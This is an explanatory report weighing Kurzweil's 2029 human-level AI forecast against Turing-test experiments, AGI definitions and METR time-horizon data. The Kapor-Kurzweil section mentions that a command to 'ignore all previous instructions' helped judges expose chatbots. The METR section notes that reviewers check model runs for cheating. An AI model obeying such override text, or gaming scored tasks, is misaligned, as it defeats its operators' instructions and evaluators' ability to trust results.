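# Human-Level AI by 2029: Kurzweil's Forecast and the Hardware It Would Need

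## What Kurzweil predicted and how to test it

Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that machines will match human intelligence by 2029. Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, is a principal researcher at Google. He has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 1960s and is known for inventions in text recognition, speech recognition and musical synthesis. As of December 2026, about three years remain, and much of what the forecast depends on already exists and can be measured.

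### The wording from 1999 to 2026

Kurzweil published the first version of his forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He recalls in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that the earlier book predicted an AI would pass a Turing test by 2029. In this test, based on a 1950 proposal by the British mathematician Alan Turing, judges chat by text and try to tell a machine from a person.

Kurzweil also described a route to human-level AI. "By 2029, we will have the ability to scan someone's brain," he said in March 1999 in the Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, and engineers could then re-create its processes "in a neural computer of sufficient capacity". He expected this to be routine by 2040. No laboratory is close to scanning a human brain in such detail, which counts against this route. It counts much less against the 2029 date, because a machine could pass a Turing test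 without copying anyone's brain, and today's AI systems learn from text and other data instead.

Few specialists agreed with him at the time. In a 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he recalled a Stanford conference where the experts accepted that human-level AI would come but expected it to take a hundred years on average. This is his own account, and its details vary. He put attendance at about a thousand in the interview and at several hundred in a 2025 talk, transcribed on LifeArchitect.ai's page *Ray Kurzweil*.

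In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) Kurzweil kept the date. The research group AI Impacts quotes him in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) as expecting computers to pass the Turing test, showing "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans, by the end of the 2020s". In his 2024 book he repeats the prediction and adds that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since solving every mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it wasn't human. He therefore thinks that an AI able to pass would already surpass the best humans in most fields. His version of the test is also harder than most, because it uses the rules that he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor set for their bet on the outcome.

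More recently Kurzweil has tended to speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for human-level AI across a wide range of tasks. On Science Friday in June 2024, he loosely described it as a computer that can do "anything a human can do". Eight days later he gave a tighter definition while correcting Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, who had understood one of his interviews to mean that the date had slipped to perhaps 2032. Marcus (2024) published the correction in *clarification from ray kurzweil*. Kurzweil said that AGI still meant "AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can" and that he still expected it by 2029. He added that writing as well as the best human poets was a higher bar and might take longer.

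Four months later, Kurzweil seemed to set a higher bar. In an October 2024 conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, also transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he agreed that the AI of 2029 would equal or beat any human at whatever that person does, as machines already do at the board game Go. An AI that writes competent verse but no great poems would meet the June definition but not the October one. The June definition deserves more weight because it is a written correction, whereas Kurzweil was speaking loosely in October.

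Kurzweil has kept his date. "Artificial general intelligence will be here by 2029," he told an audience in Barcelona in March 2025. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, a summary on a company website, quotes him as saying "I still predict 2029" in another podcast with Diamandis, apparently from January 2026. He noted that Elon Musk expected AGI in 2026, and said that some things would "remind us of AGI" by then but that people would not be convinced until later, maybe in 2027 or 2028. This adds another standard, which is whether people are convinced. That could happen years after the capability exists, or before it does if fluent conversation impresses people too easily.

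### The separate date of 2045

Kurzweil's other well-known forecast is a "singularity" in 2045. He borrows the term from physics as a metaphor for a change too large to see beyond. By 2045, he expects people to have merged with AI, with their brains connected directly to computers in the cloud and human intelligence increased a millionfold. Human-level AI is an earlier stage, so the 2029 forecast could come true even if the 2045 one fails.

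The technology for merging is at a much earlier stage than AI. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported that Kurzweil had become an adviser to Subsense. The company hopes to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and use them, with a special cap, to read and stimulate neurons. It has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice.

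The later date rests on a separate calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructed from the 2005 book. Kurzweil assumed that all living human brains together do about 10²⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. Since $1 trillion is a billion times $1,000, each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts objected that the billion-fold threshold is arbitrary. On Kurzweil's own figures, yearly production would equal all human brains in the early 2030s, and it is unclear why that would not already transform society.

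In October 2024, Diamandis asked Kurzweil a similar question: why the singularity would take until 2045 if human-level AI arrives in 2029 and keeps doubling in power. Kurzweil answered that progress would be exponential but would not happen in a fraction of a second, and that the singularity requires people to merge with the machines, which takes longer than building them.

In 2026 several technology leaders said that the singularity had already begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) lists Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, who dated it to January 1. They use the word roughly as the science fiction author Vernor Vinge did in 1993, to mean the point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. Kahn's evidence fits that meaning. For example, new incorporations through Stripe's service for founders more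 than doubled, and in October OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers that addressed more than 370 open problems. Someone can accept all this and still doubt that AI can do every mental task an educated person can, so these statements don't settle whether the 2029 forecast is right.

### The argument for 2029

Kurzweil bases his forecast on the falling price of computing. He argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. By his count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote his 2024 book as it did in 2005. If a brain does a fixed amount of computing each second, that amount will eventually become affordable as long as the price keeps falling.

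Kurzweil's forecast also depends on software. In 2005 he called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from studying the brain. He thought it would arrive in time because brain research was growing exponentially too. By his figures, the resolution of scanning tools and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year, and researchers were quickly turning new data into working models. In the 2024 book he credits better algorithms and large datasets, which let machines learn from examples. Once both the hardware and software are in place, he expects human-level AI by the end of the 2020s.

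AI Impacts pointed out a gap in the software half of Kurzweil's argument. He argued that understanding of the brain would grow fast, but he did not say how many years this would take or compare it with the pace of hardware, so his argument gave no assurance that the software would be ready when the hardware was. Others, such as Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, doubted that this understanding grows exponentially at all. That dispute matters less now because the software developed since then draws little on brain scans. The gap remains, though, because cheap computing does not determine when software will be good enough, and the only way to find out is to test the software.

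People had made dated forecasts of human-level AI long before 1999. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years". In the same year I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers to have humanlike abilities "by around 2010". All three appear in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue that lists only failed and still open predictions, and so cannot show how often such forecasts fail. Moravec argued from the exponential growth of computing, as Kurzweil did later, but his date was nineteen years earlier than Kurzweil's. The same argument can give different years, depending on the figures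 used. Kurzweil added a definite test to go with the date, and he has kept to the same year for 27 years.

### Terms for measuring computing

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.1. FLOPs measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed. A machine that does 500 such multiplications in one second runs at 500 FLOP/s. Some writers use "FLOPS" for both, which makes them easy to confuse.

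The numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10³ is 1,000 and 10¹⁵ is a one followed by fifteen zeros. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding the small raised numbers, so a chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁷ seconds, nearly four months, does 10²² FLOP. This notation can make huge gaps look small. A computer that does 10²³ FLOP in one day would need almost three years to do 10²⁶, which is a thousand times as much.

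An AI model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A tiny model might guess the monthly rent of a flat from its floor area with the formula "rent = a × area + b", which has two parameters, a and b. Training is the one-time computation that sets the parameters. It compares the formula's guesses with a few thousand real rents and changes a and b little by little until the errors are small. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. If training ends with a at 20 and b at 300, the model's guess for a flat of 50 square metres is 20 × 50 + 300, or 1,300. This calculation takes two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition.

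The distinction between training and inference also applies to the largest language models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A company pays for training once and for inference every time someone asks a question. Estimates of "the computing that human-level AI needs" may refer to training, which is measured in FLOP, or to inference, which is usually measured in FLOP/s.

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed these chips for video games, where a computer has to do the same small calculation for each of a million or more dots on the screen. A GPU does thousands of these calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor. AI models also need many similar calculations done at once.

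A chip must also fetch the model's parameters from memory. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes of data the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units each second. A parameter often takes up two bytes, and at that size a model with 100 billion parameters fills 200 billion bytes. If the memory can deliver 4 trillion bytes a second, reading the whole model once takes a twentieth of a second, however fast the arithmetic units are. A chip's FLOP/s rating is therefore not enough on its own to predict how fast a model will run on it.

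### Two meanings of "architecture"

People who say that AI needs a new architecture may mean new hardware or a new model design. In computer engineering, architecture is the design of chips and computers, including what units a processor has, where the memory sits and how thousands of processors connect. In AI research, it is the design of the model, meaning which mathematical operations it performs and in what order. Most large language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

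The hardware and the model's design can change separately. Moving a transformer from GPUs to another chip changes its speed, cost and power use but leaves its answers almost the same. Researchers can also replace the transformer with another design and keep using the same GPUs. The main exception is hardware built around one kind of model, such as neuromorphic chips, which use artificial neurons that exchange brief pulses. An argument that transformers cannot reason properly is therefore not evidence that GPUs are too slow, and building a faster chip would not refute it.

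Kurzweil's forecast could still be right if human-level AI needs new kinds of chips. The price trend he relies on runs from relays and vacuum tubes to transistors and integrated circuits, and he expects new technologies to continue it after transistors reach their physical limits. If present chips are inadequate, the 2029 date is in doubt only if their successors cannot be ready in sufficient numbers within three years.

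### The deadline and the order of the questions

"By 2029" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. This report uses the later deadline, December 31, 2029, because it better fits Kurzweil's 2005 phrase "by the end of the 2020s". Counting from December 2026, that leaves about three years instead of two, and anything that doubles every year would double once more in the extra year.

Judging the forecast then means answering these questions, in this order:

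1. What counts as human-level?
2. How close are current systems to that standard?
3. How much computing does a human brain do?
4. How much computing does it take to train such an AI?
5. How much hardware will exist by the end of 2029?
6. Are current chips too slow for the job?
7. Does the job require new processors and computer systems, and could they be ready in time?
8. Does the AI model itself need a new design?
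9. What dates do other forecasters give, and how good are their reasons?

The order matters because early errors carry into later steps. Someone who takes "human-level" to mean passing for a person in a short chat will look at different tests from someone who takes it to mean doing every task an educated person can do, and will reach a different conclusion about how much progress is still needed. Errors in estimating the brain's computing power can matter even more. Kurzweil estimates that computing per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. At that pace, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate, which is about ten doublings, shifts the date when a given budget buys a brain's worth of computing by more than thirteen years. The same error would affect which chips seem adequate, since a processor that is just fast enough under the lower estimate is a thousand times too slow under the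 higher one.

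## Deciding what counts as human-level

The same AI can be human-level by one standard and fall well short by another. Standards differ in whom the AI has to match (an average person, an educated one or the best expert alive), how many tasks count, whether physical work is among them, and who judges the result. AI already meets the loosest standard in common use, which is to pass for a person in a few minutes of text chat.

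### Passing for a person in a short chat

Turing left most details of his test open and never set the pass mark that people often credit to him. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge, after five minutes of questions, would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI that imitates people, notes that this prediction was not part of the test. A machine that fools 30% of judges has therefore matched a 1950 forecast, even though most judges identified it. The same paper describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted with one partner for two minutes. Players who faced a bot recognised it only 60% of the time.

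The best evidence on short chats comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first circulated in 2025. Each judge texted with a person and an AI at once on a split screen, then said which was the person. If judges couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the AI about half the time. In the five-minute version, 284 people played 1,023 games. Some were students in San Diego and the rest were paid online participants.

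The researchers ran two of the models with and without a "persona" prompt, an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak opponent. A later, fifteen-minute version of the experiment used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

| AI system | Judged to be the human, 5 minutes | Judged to be the human, 15 minutes |
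|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Judges decided that GPT-4.5, not the real person, was the human almost three-quarters of the time, partly because its mistakes and casual writing fit their idea of a human.

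The test depends little on ability. GPT-4o could write computer programs and ELIZA could not, yet judges judged the two to be human about equally often. Judges asked questions of knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. Ben Bergen, one of the two researchers, said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

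Later in 2026, in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen addressed two weaknesses of that experiment, the hand-written persona and the short time allowed. They tested GPT-5.2 in Finnish and expected it to fail, because models see much less Finnish than English in training and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They gave the model the same game description as the human players and let it write its own prompt. Each judge sent questions to a person and the model and saw both answers side by side. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which met the researchers' criterion for a pass.

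Judges asked only about five questions per game on average, so these games were less thorough tests than their length suggests. The sample was also small: with 36 games, the result is compatible with judges who can identify the human about two times in three. A criterion of "no significant difference from chance" is easier to meet with fewer games, so the Finnish study is weaker evidence than the American one.

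Speech is harder for machines than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), the best system in English passed for human in 38% of cases, compared with 87% for human speakers. Several systems in that study were old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

### The Kapor-Kurzweil wager

Kurzweil's 2002 bet with Kapor uses text only but is much stricter than these experiments. Kapor bet that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stake at $20,000, which goes to the winner's chosen charity, either the Electronic Frontier Foundation for Kapor or the Kurzweil Foundation for Kurzweil. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

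Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. One trial works like this:

1. A committee of three appoints three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the machine to seem human. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, fill two of the committee's seats and choose the third member together. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.
2. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total. Any candidate may invent a life story.
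3. Each judge then says whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).
4. The machine passes only if it meets two conditions. At least two of the three judges must call it human, and its median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

The median is the middle value when the three ranks are put in order. In the invented trial below, judges A and B mistake the machine for a human and Foil 3 for a machine. Judge C identifies the machine correctly.

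| Candidate | Judge A's rank | Judge B's rank | Judge C's rank | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foil 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Machine | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The machine fooled two judges, so it meets the first condition. To meet the second, its median rank must match or beat those of two foils. Its median of 2 beats only Foil 3's, so it narrowly fails the second condition and therefore the trial. If Judge A had put the machine third and Foil 2 second, both would have had a median of 2, and the machine would have passed because a tie counts in its favour.

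Even a perfect imitator would often fail. Without ties, the rank condition requires the machine to finish first or second out of four, and a real person in its place, exactly as convincing as the foils, would do that only half the time. Ties raise the odds somewhat. An official session includes at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the machine has to pass. If the committee required all three, a perfect imitator would fail more often than not, so the number required could decide the bet.

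The rules also require the judges and foils to be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through an external computer. Kurzweil and Kapor presumably wanted to stop judges from getting help, but a literal reading might exclude anyone who regularly uses a chatbot at work.

### Kapor's doubts and Kurzweil's reply

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that a machine lacks the human experience it would need to discuss. People have bodies, senses and emotions, which shape what they think and remember. A determined judge could therefore expose a machine by asking about physical and emotional life. He argued that a machine couldn't make up for this lack of experience by scanning a whole library, because most of what people know from experience is tacit, meaning that they never put it into words.

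He also doubted that the brain is a computer in the relevant sense. Earlier generations compared it to a telephone switchboard, and he expected the computer metaphor to be abandoned too. He pointed to AI's own record as well. In the 1980s investors backed expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to specialist problems, and many of the companies failed when the programs proved brittle.

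Kurzweil replied in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002). He agreed with Kapor about expert systems but said that future AI would rely on recognising patterns instead of following rules, and that machines would have real or virtual bodies. On consciousness, he argued that the test measures only performance, so a machine must reflect on itself convincingly, whether or not it feels anything. He called the point about experience Kapor's most compelling, but said AI could learn from contact with people and by observing human interaction over the web. He granted that defending an invented life story is harder than telling a true one, and concluded that a machine would need greater than human intelligence to pass.

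Experiments have contradicted Kapor's central point, at least for short chats. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify an AI. They attribute this to how much people have written about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, which lets a model learn from text how people describe such things. Strange inputs, such as random keystrokes or a command to ignore all previous instructions, worked better.

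Kapor's argument is still somewhat plausible when the judges are specialists. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model handled the slang and the facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. What the model lacked is close to what Kapor meant by tacit knowledge. The committee chooses the judges, and three judges who had an unusual skill in common with the human foils would be far harder to fool than three strangers making small talk.

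### What the experiments lack, and whether anyone has held an official test

None of the published experiments would settle the wager. Jones and Bergen's longest chats took fifteen minutes, an eighth of the required time, with about 22 messages in each. Their judges compared the machine with one person rather than three, and didn't judge each candidate separately or rank them. The Finnish games were longer but had the same gaps.

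More time might help the judges tell the model from the person. Among paid online participants, Llama with the persona prompt won 65% of five-minute games and 56% of fifteen-minute ones. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, and Llama still did no worse than a person would. But a two-hour test allows eight times as many messages as a fifteen-minute one, and a model has to keep its invented life consistent the whole time. Jones and Bergen suggested tests lasting an hour or more, expert judges and rewards for correct answers.

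Nobody appears to have held or announced an official session as of December 2026. Kurzweil, any committee member or the foundation can call one early, but a committee member who does so must pay for it. The foundation does not have to run more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. Kurzweil needs only one pass before the end of that year, so he could still win the bet after a failed early attempt, though the attempt would cost him money. The Metaculus forecasting question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) was still open in October 2025.

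Claims that a machine passed a Turing test outside the bet's rules haven't counted toward the bet. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made news for passing a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* reports that Kurzweil found it lacking, did not treat the bet as settled and expected a long period of dubious claims. In March 2025, in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript*, he said that this period had already begun and would last about five years, and that by 2029 everyone would accept that machines pass. The wager, however, depends only on the judges' votes.

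### Doing what an educated adult can do

Most recent definitions are based on what an AI can do, whether or not it seems human. Kurzweil's written definition, in the correction that Marcus published in June 2024, covers any cognitive task that an educated human can perform. This is broader than conversation. A machine could chat well for two hours and still be unable to do some of the things an educated adult can, such as compare two insurance policies, learn an unfamiliar program, or organise a week of meetings and notice halfway through that the plan is wrong.

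Dan Hendrycks and others proposed a similar standard in 2025. They count an AI as AGI if it equals or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency" (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*), meaning the breadth of what it can do and how well it does it. So an AI cannot make up for a missing ability by being brilliant at another. An AI that proves theorems but forgets yesterday's instructions lacks an ability that nearly every educated adult has.

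The "educated adult" standard is still vague about reliability. Suppose an AI can complete each of a hundred ordinary office tasks, but on a typical day it gets five badly wrong without noticing. It meets the standard if the test is whether it can do the tasks, but it may not if the test is whether it could replace a careful employee. Anyone using the standard should say how often the AI has to succeed and how much supervision it may have.

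A list of tasks is more definite. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, agreed on ten tasks for a bet about AI progress. The tasks, which came from Marcus's earlier writing, include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. In 2022 Marcus had challenged Elon Musk to a bet on when AGI would arrive. One of his conditions was that AI could turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Supporters raised the stake to $500,000, and the writer Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet online alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's. Musk did not respond.

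Roytburg presents the ten tasks as a way to make the educated-adult definition concrete, but they do not fit it well. They include following a comedy, which almost any adult can do, and writing an Oscar-winning screenplay, which very few educated adults could do. An AI might therefore meet the Hendrycks definition and still fail several of the tasks. An AI could also pass all ten without meeting the definition, because ten tasks are few enough for developers to work on one by one, and success on them would not prove that the AI can do others.

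### Matching experts in every field

Kurzweil has also used a stricter standard than his written definition. In the March 2025 TWiT interview, he called his definition of AGI "pretty comprehensive" and said a single AI would have the skills of experts in all fields at once. He added that AI was "not quite there yet". A lawyer summarizing *The Singularity is Nearer* for JD Supra (2024) reads the book the same way, with AGI as smart as the top specialists in law, medicine, science, engineering and every other field.

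No person could meet this standard. A good cardiologist is not also a leading tax lawyer, a structural engineer and a historian of Japan. The standard requires many more skills than one educated adult has, and a higher level in each.

Machines are often better at difficult specialist work than at easy everyday work, so an AI may not match an educated adult before it reaches expert level. It could advise on a rare disease better than most doctors and still need help to move files between two websites. If Kurzweil's expert standard covers only professional expertise, an AI might meet it before the educated-adult standard. If it also includes everything ordinary people can do, as "anything a human can do" suggests, the educated-adult standard comes first by definition.

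The most precise definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public who answer regular surveys. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the criteria. The AI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

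If a lawyer's job consisted of 20 equally important tasks, the AI would have to beat a 90th-percentile lawyer on at least 18 of them. For a task that takes the lawyer four hours at $100 an hour, or $400 in total, using the AI could cost up to $2,000. The AI would have to do equally well in every other occupation the definition covers, such as accounting, translation and psychology, and failing in just one would mean it did not meet the definition.

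Because of LEAP's cost limit, a system could meet Kurzweil's standard but not LEAP's. Suppose a laboratory builds a system in 2029 that matches the best experts in every field but costs twenty times as much to run as the people it could replace. It would be AGI by Kurzweil's standard, making his forecast correct, but it would not count under LEAP's until its running cost fell by three-quarters.

LEAP's forecast is for the year when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The survey's footnote instead describes it as the first year in which a commercial AI beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This wording raises the level from the 90th percentile to the very best, but it requires only most tasks instead of every occupation and drops the cost limit. Anyone quoting LEAP's dates, which are much later than Kurzweil's, should say which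 wording they mean.

### Jensen Huang's declaration

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. He deleted an earlier post in which he had put the number at 300,000. By Roytburg's count, Huang had twice before declared that AGI had arrived. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, Kahn (2026) covered Huang's March announcement on Lex Fridman's podcast and noted that recent research papers contradicted his claim.

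In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, and his September post did not mention this definition. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this remained hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent on its own, had done it.

Huang's March definition is also a strange measure of human-level intelligence. Most educated people never found a billion-dollar company, so an AI's failure to do so would not show that it is less capable than they are. Success would not prove general ability either, because a company can become very valuable through one good product, lucky timing or investors' enthusiasm.

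Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, because AI companies buy Nvidia's chips. This is a good reason not to let him decide whether AGI has been reached, but it is not evidence about what Astra can do.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, objected more directly. He found the models astounding but said that by the educated-adult standard, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". The weekend of the announcement, he had asked GPT-5.6, not the newer Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This is exactly the kind of test the standard calls for, and it shows that a strong model of 2026 was not yet as independent as an educated adult. However, it is a single task, and it doesn't show how much Astra improved on GPT-5.6.

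Halperin also looks at financial markets. He reasons that AI which greatly speeds up economic growth would raise real (after-inflation) interest rates by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Leaders of AI companies talk of growth of 5% or 10% or more, but real rates are far below what that would imply, and Astra's release barely moved them. This shows that investors do not expect explosive growth soon. They could still think that AI can do what an educated adult does, if they expect companies to adopt it slowly or the gains to be modest.

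### Choosing a standard and keeping to it

The usual mistake in these debates is to argue for one standard with evidence about another. For example, GPT-4.5's 73% win rate does not show that AI has reached expert level, and Halperin's playlists do not show that AI cannot pass for human in a chat. Huang supported his claim in a September post by naming a model and the number of chips it took to train, neither of which bears on whether an AI can build a billion-dollar company.

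Some researchers would drop the comparison with people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an August 2026 *Science* article arguing that AI research should stop asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human. That may be good advice for designing useful AI, but it doesn't help with Kurzweil's forecast, which is about matching humans.

The fairest main standard for Kurzweil's forecast is his written definition of June 2024. It covers far more than conversation, but leaves out physical work, which depends on robots as well as intelligence. It doesn't specify who judges success or how often the AI must succeed. A reasonable practical reading is that the AI can take on nearly any mental task an employer could give a graduate working from home, and finish it about as reliably with no more supervision.

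The wager is better treated as a separate question, because an AI could win it for Kurzweil without being able to do much of a graduate's work. An AI that could do all of that work could still lose the bet because it is poor at pretending to be a person, a skill that AI companies have little commercial reason to develop.

The table below lists the standards roughly from loosest to strictest. Some neighbouring standards could change places, because one may require more skill and the other a wider range of tasks. The last row is a literal reading of the loose description Kurzweil gave on Science Friday in June 2024.

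| Standard | What the AI must do | Does physical work count? | Who decides? | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Turing test (Jones and Bergen) | Win about half of its text contests against a person, in 5 or 15 minutes | No | Students and paid online participants | Yes, with a persona prompt |
| Kapor-Kurzweil wager | Fool two of three judges in two-hour chats and match the median rank of two foils | No | Three judges whom a committee appoints | Unknown, as no official session appears to have taken place |
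| Huang, March 2026 | Create a company worth $1 billion | Not stated | Nobody named | Not shown; Luria called it hypothetical in September |
| Kurzweil's written definition, June 2024 | Do any cognitive task an educated human can | No | Nobody named | Probably not, as even strong models have needed supervision on everyday tasks |
| Hendrycks and others, 2025 | Match a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency | No | Researchers, from test results | No, according to Halperin; yes, if Huang's declaration applies to this standard |
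| Marcus and Brundage's list | Do ten set tasks, from following a film to writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay | No | The bettors' terms, task by task | Nobody has shown all ten |
| Kurzweil, March 2025 | Do what an expert in every field can do | Not stated | Nobody named | Not shown |
| LEAP, 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | No | A majority of the panel | No; the panel still treated it as a future event in spring 2026 |
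| "Anything a human can do" | Do every human task | Yes, if taken literally | Nobody named | No |

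## Measuring how close current systems are

No single test covers nearly every mental task an employer could give a graduate working from home. Researchers measure parts of that range instead, such as how long a programming task an AI can finish, or how much freelance work it can do well enough to sell. The results in late 2026 are very uneven. AI has settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Yet when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, none met the standard it sets for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

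### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely quoted measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score.
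2. Skilled professionals do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years of experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people who needed two hours and eight hours is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8).
3. The model attempts each task six times, using software tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

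The curve is a logistic one, which has a flattened S shape. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time people need, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. Suppose a model has h = 16 hours and b = 0.85. The formula then gives it an 80% chance on tasks of about 3.1 hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about four minutes.

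METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The four-minute figure therefore only illustrates how fast the curve falls. Even the 80% figure depends on the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

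A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, rather than how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and always failed about a third.

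### The latest values and the pace of doubling

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set from 170 to 228, found a similar doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days from 2023 onward and 89 days from 2024 onward.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
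|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The value for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to that length.

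The widening intervals are a sign of saturation, which happens when a test has too few hard tasks to separate strong models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

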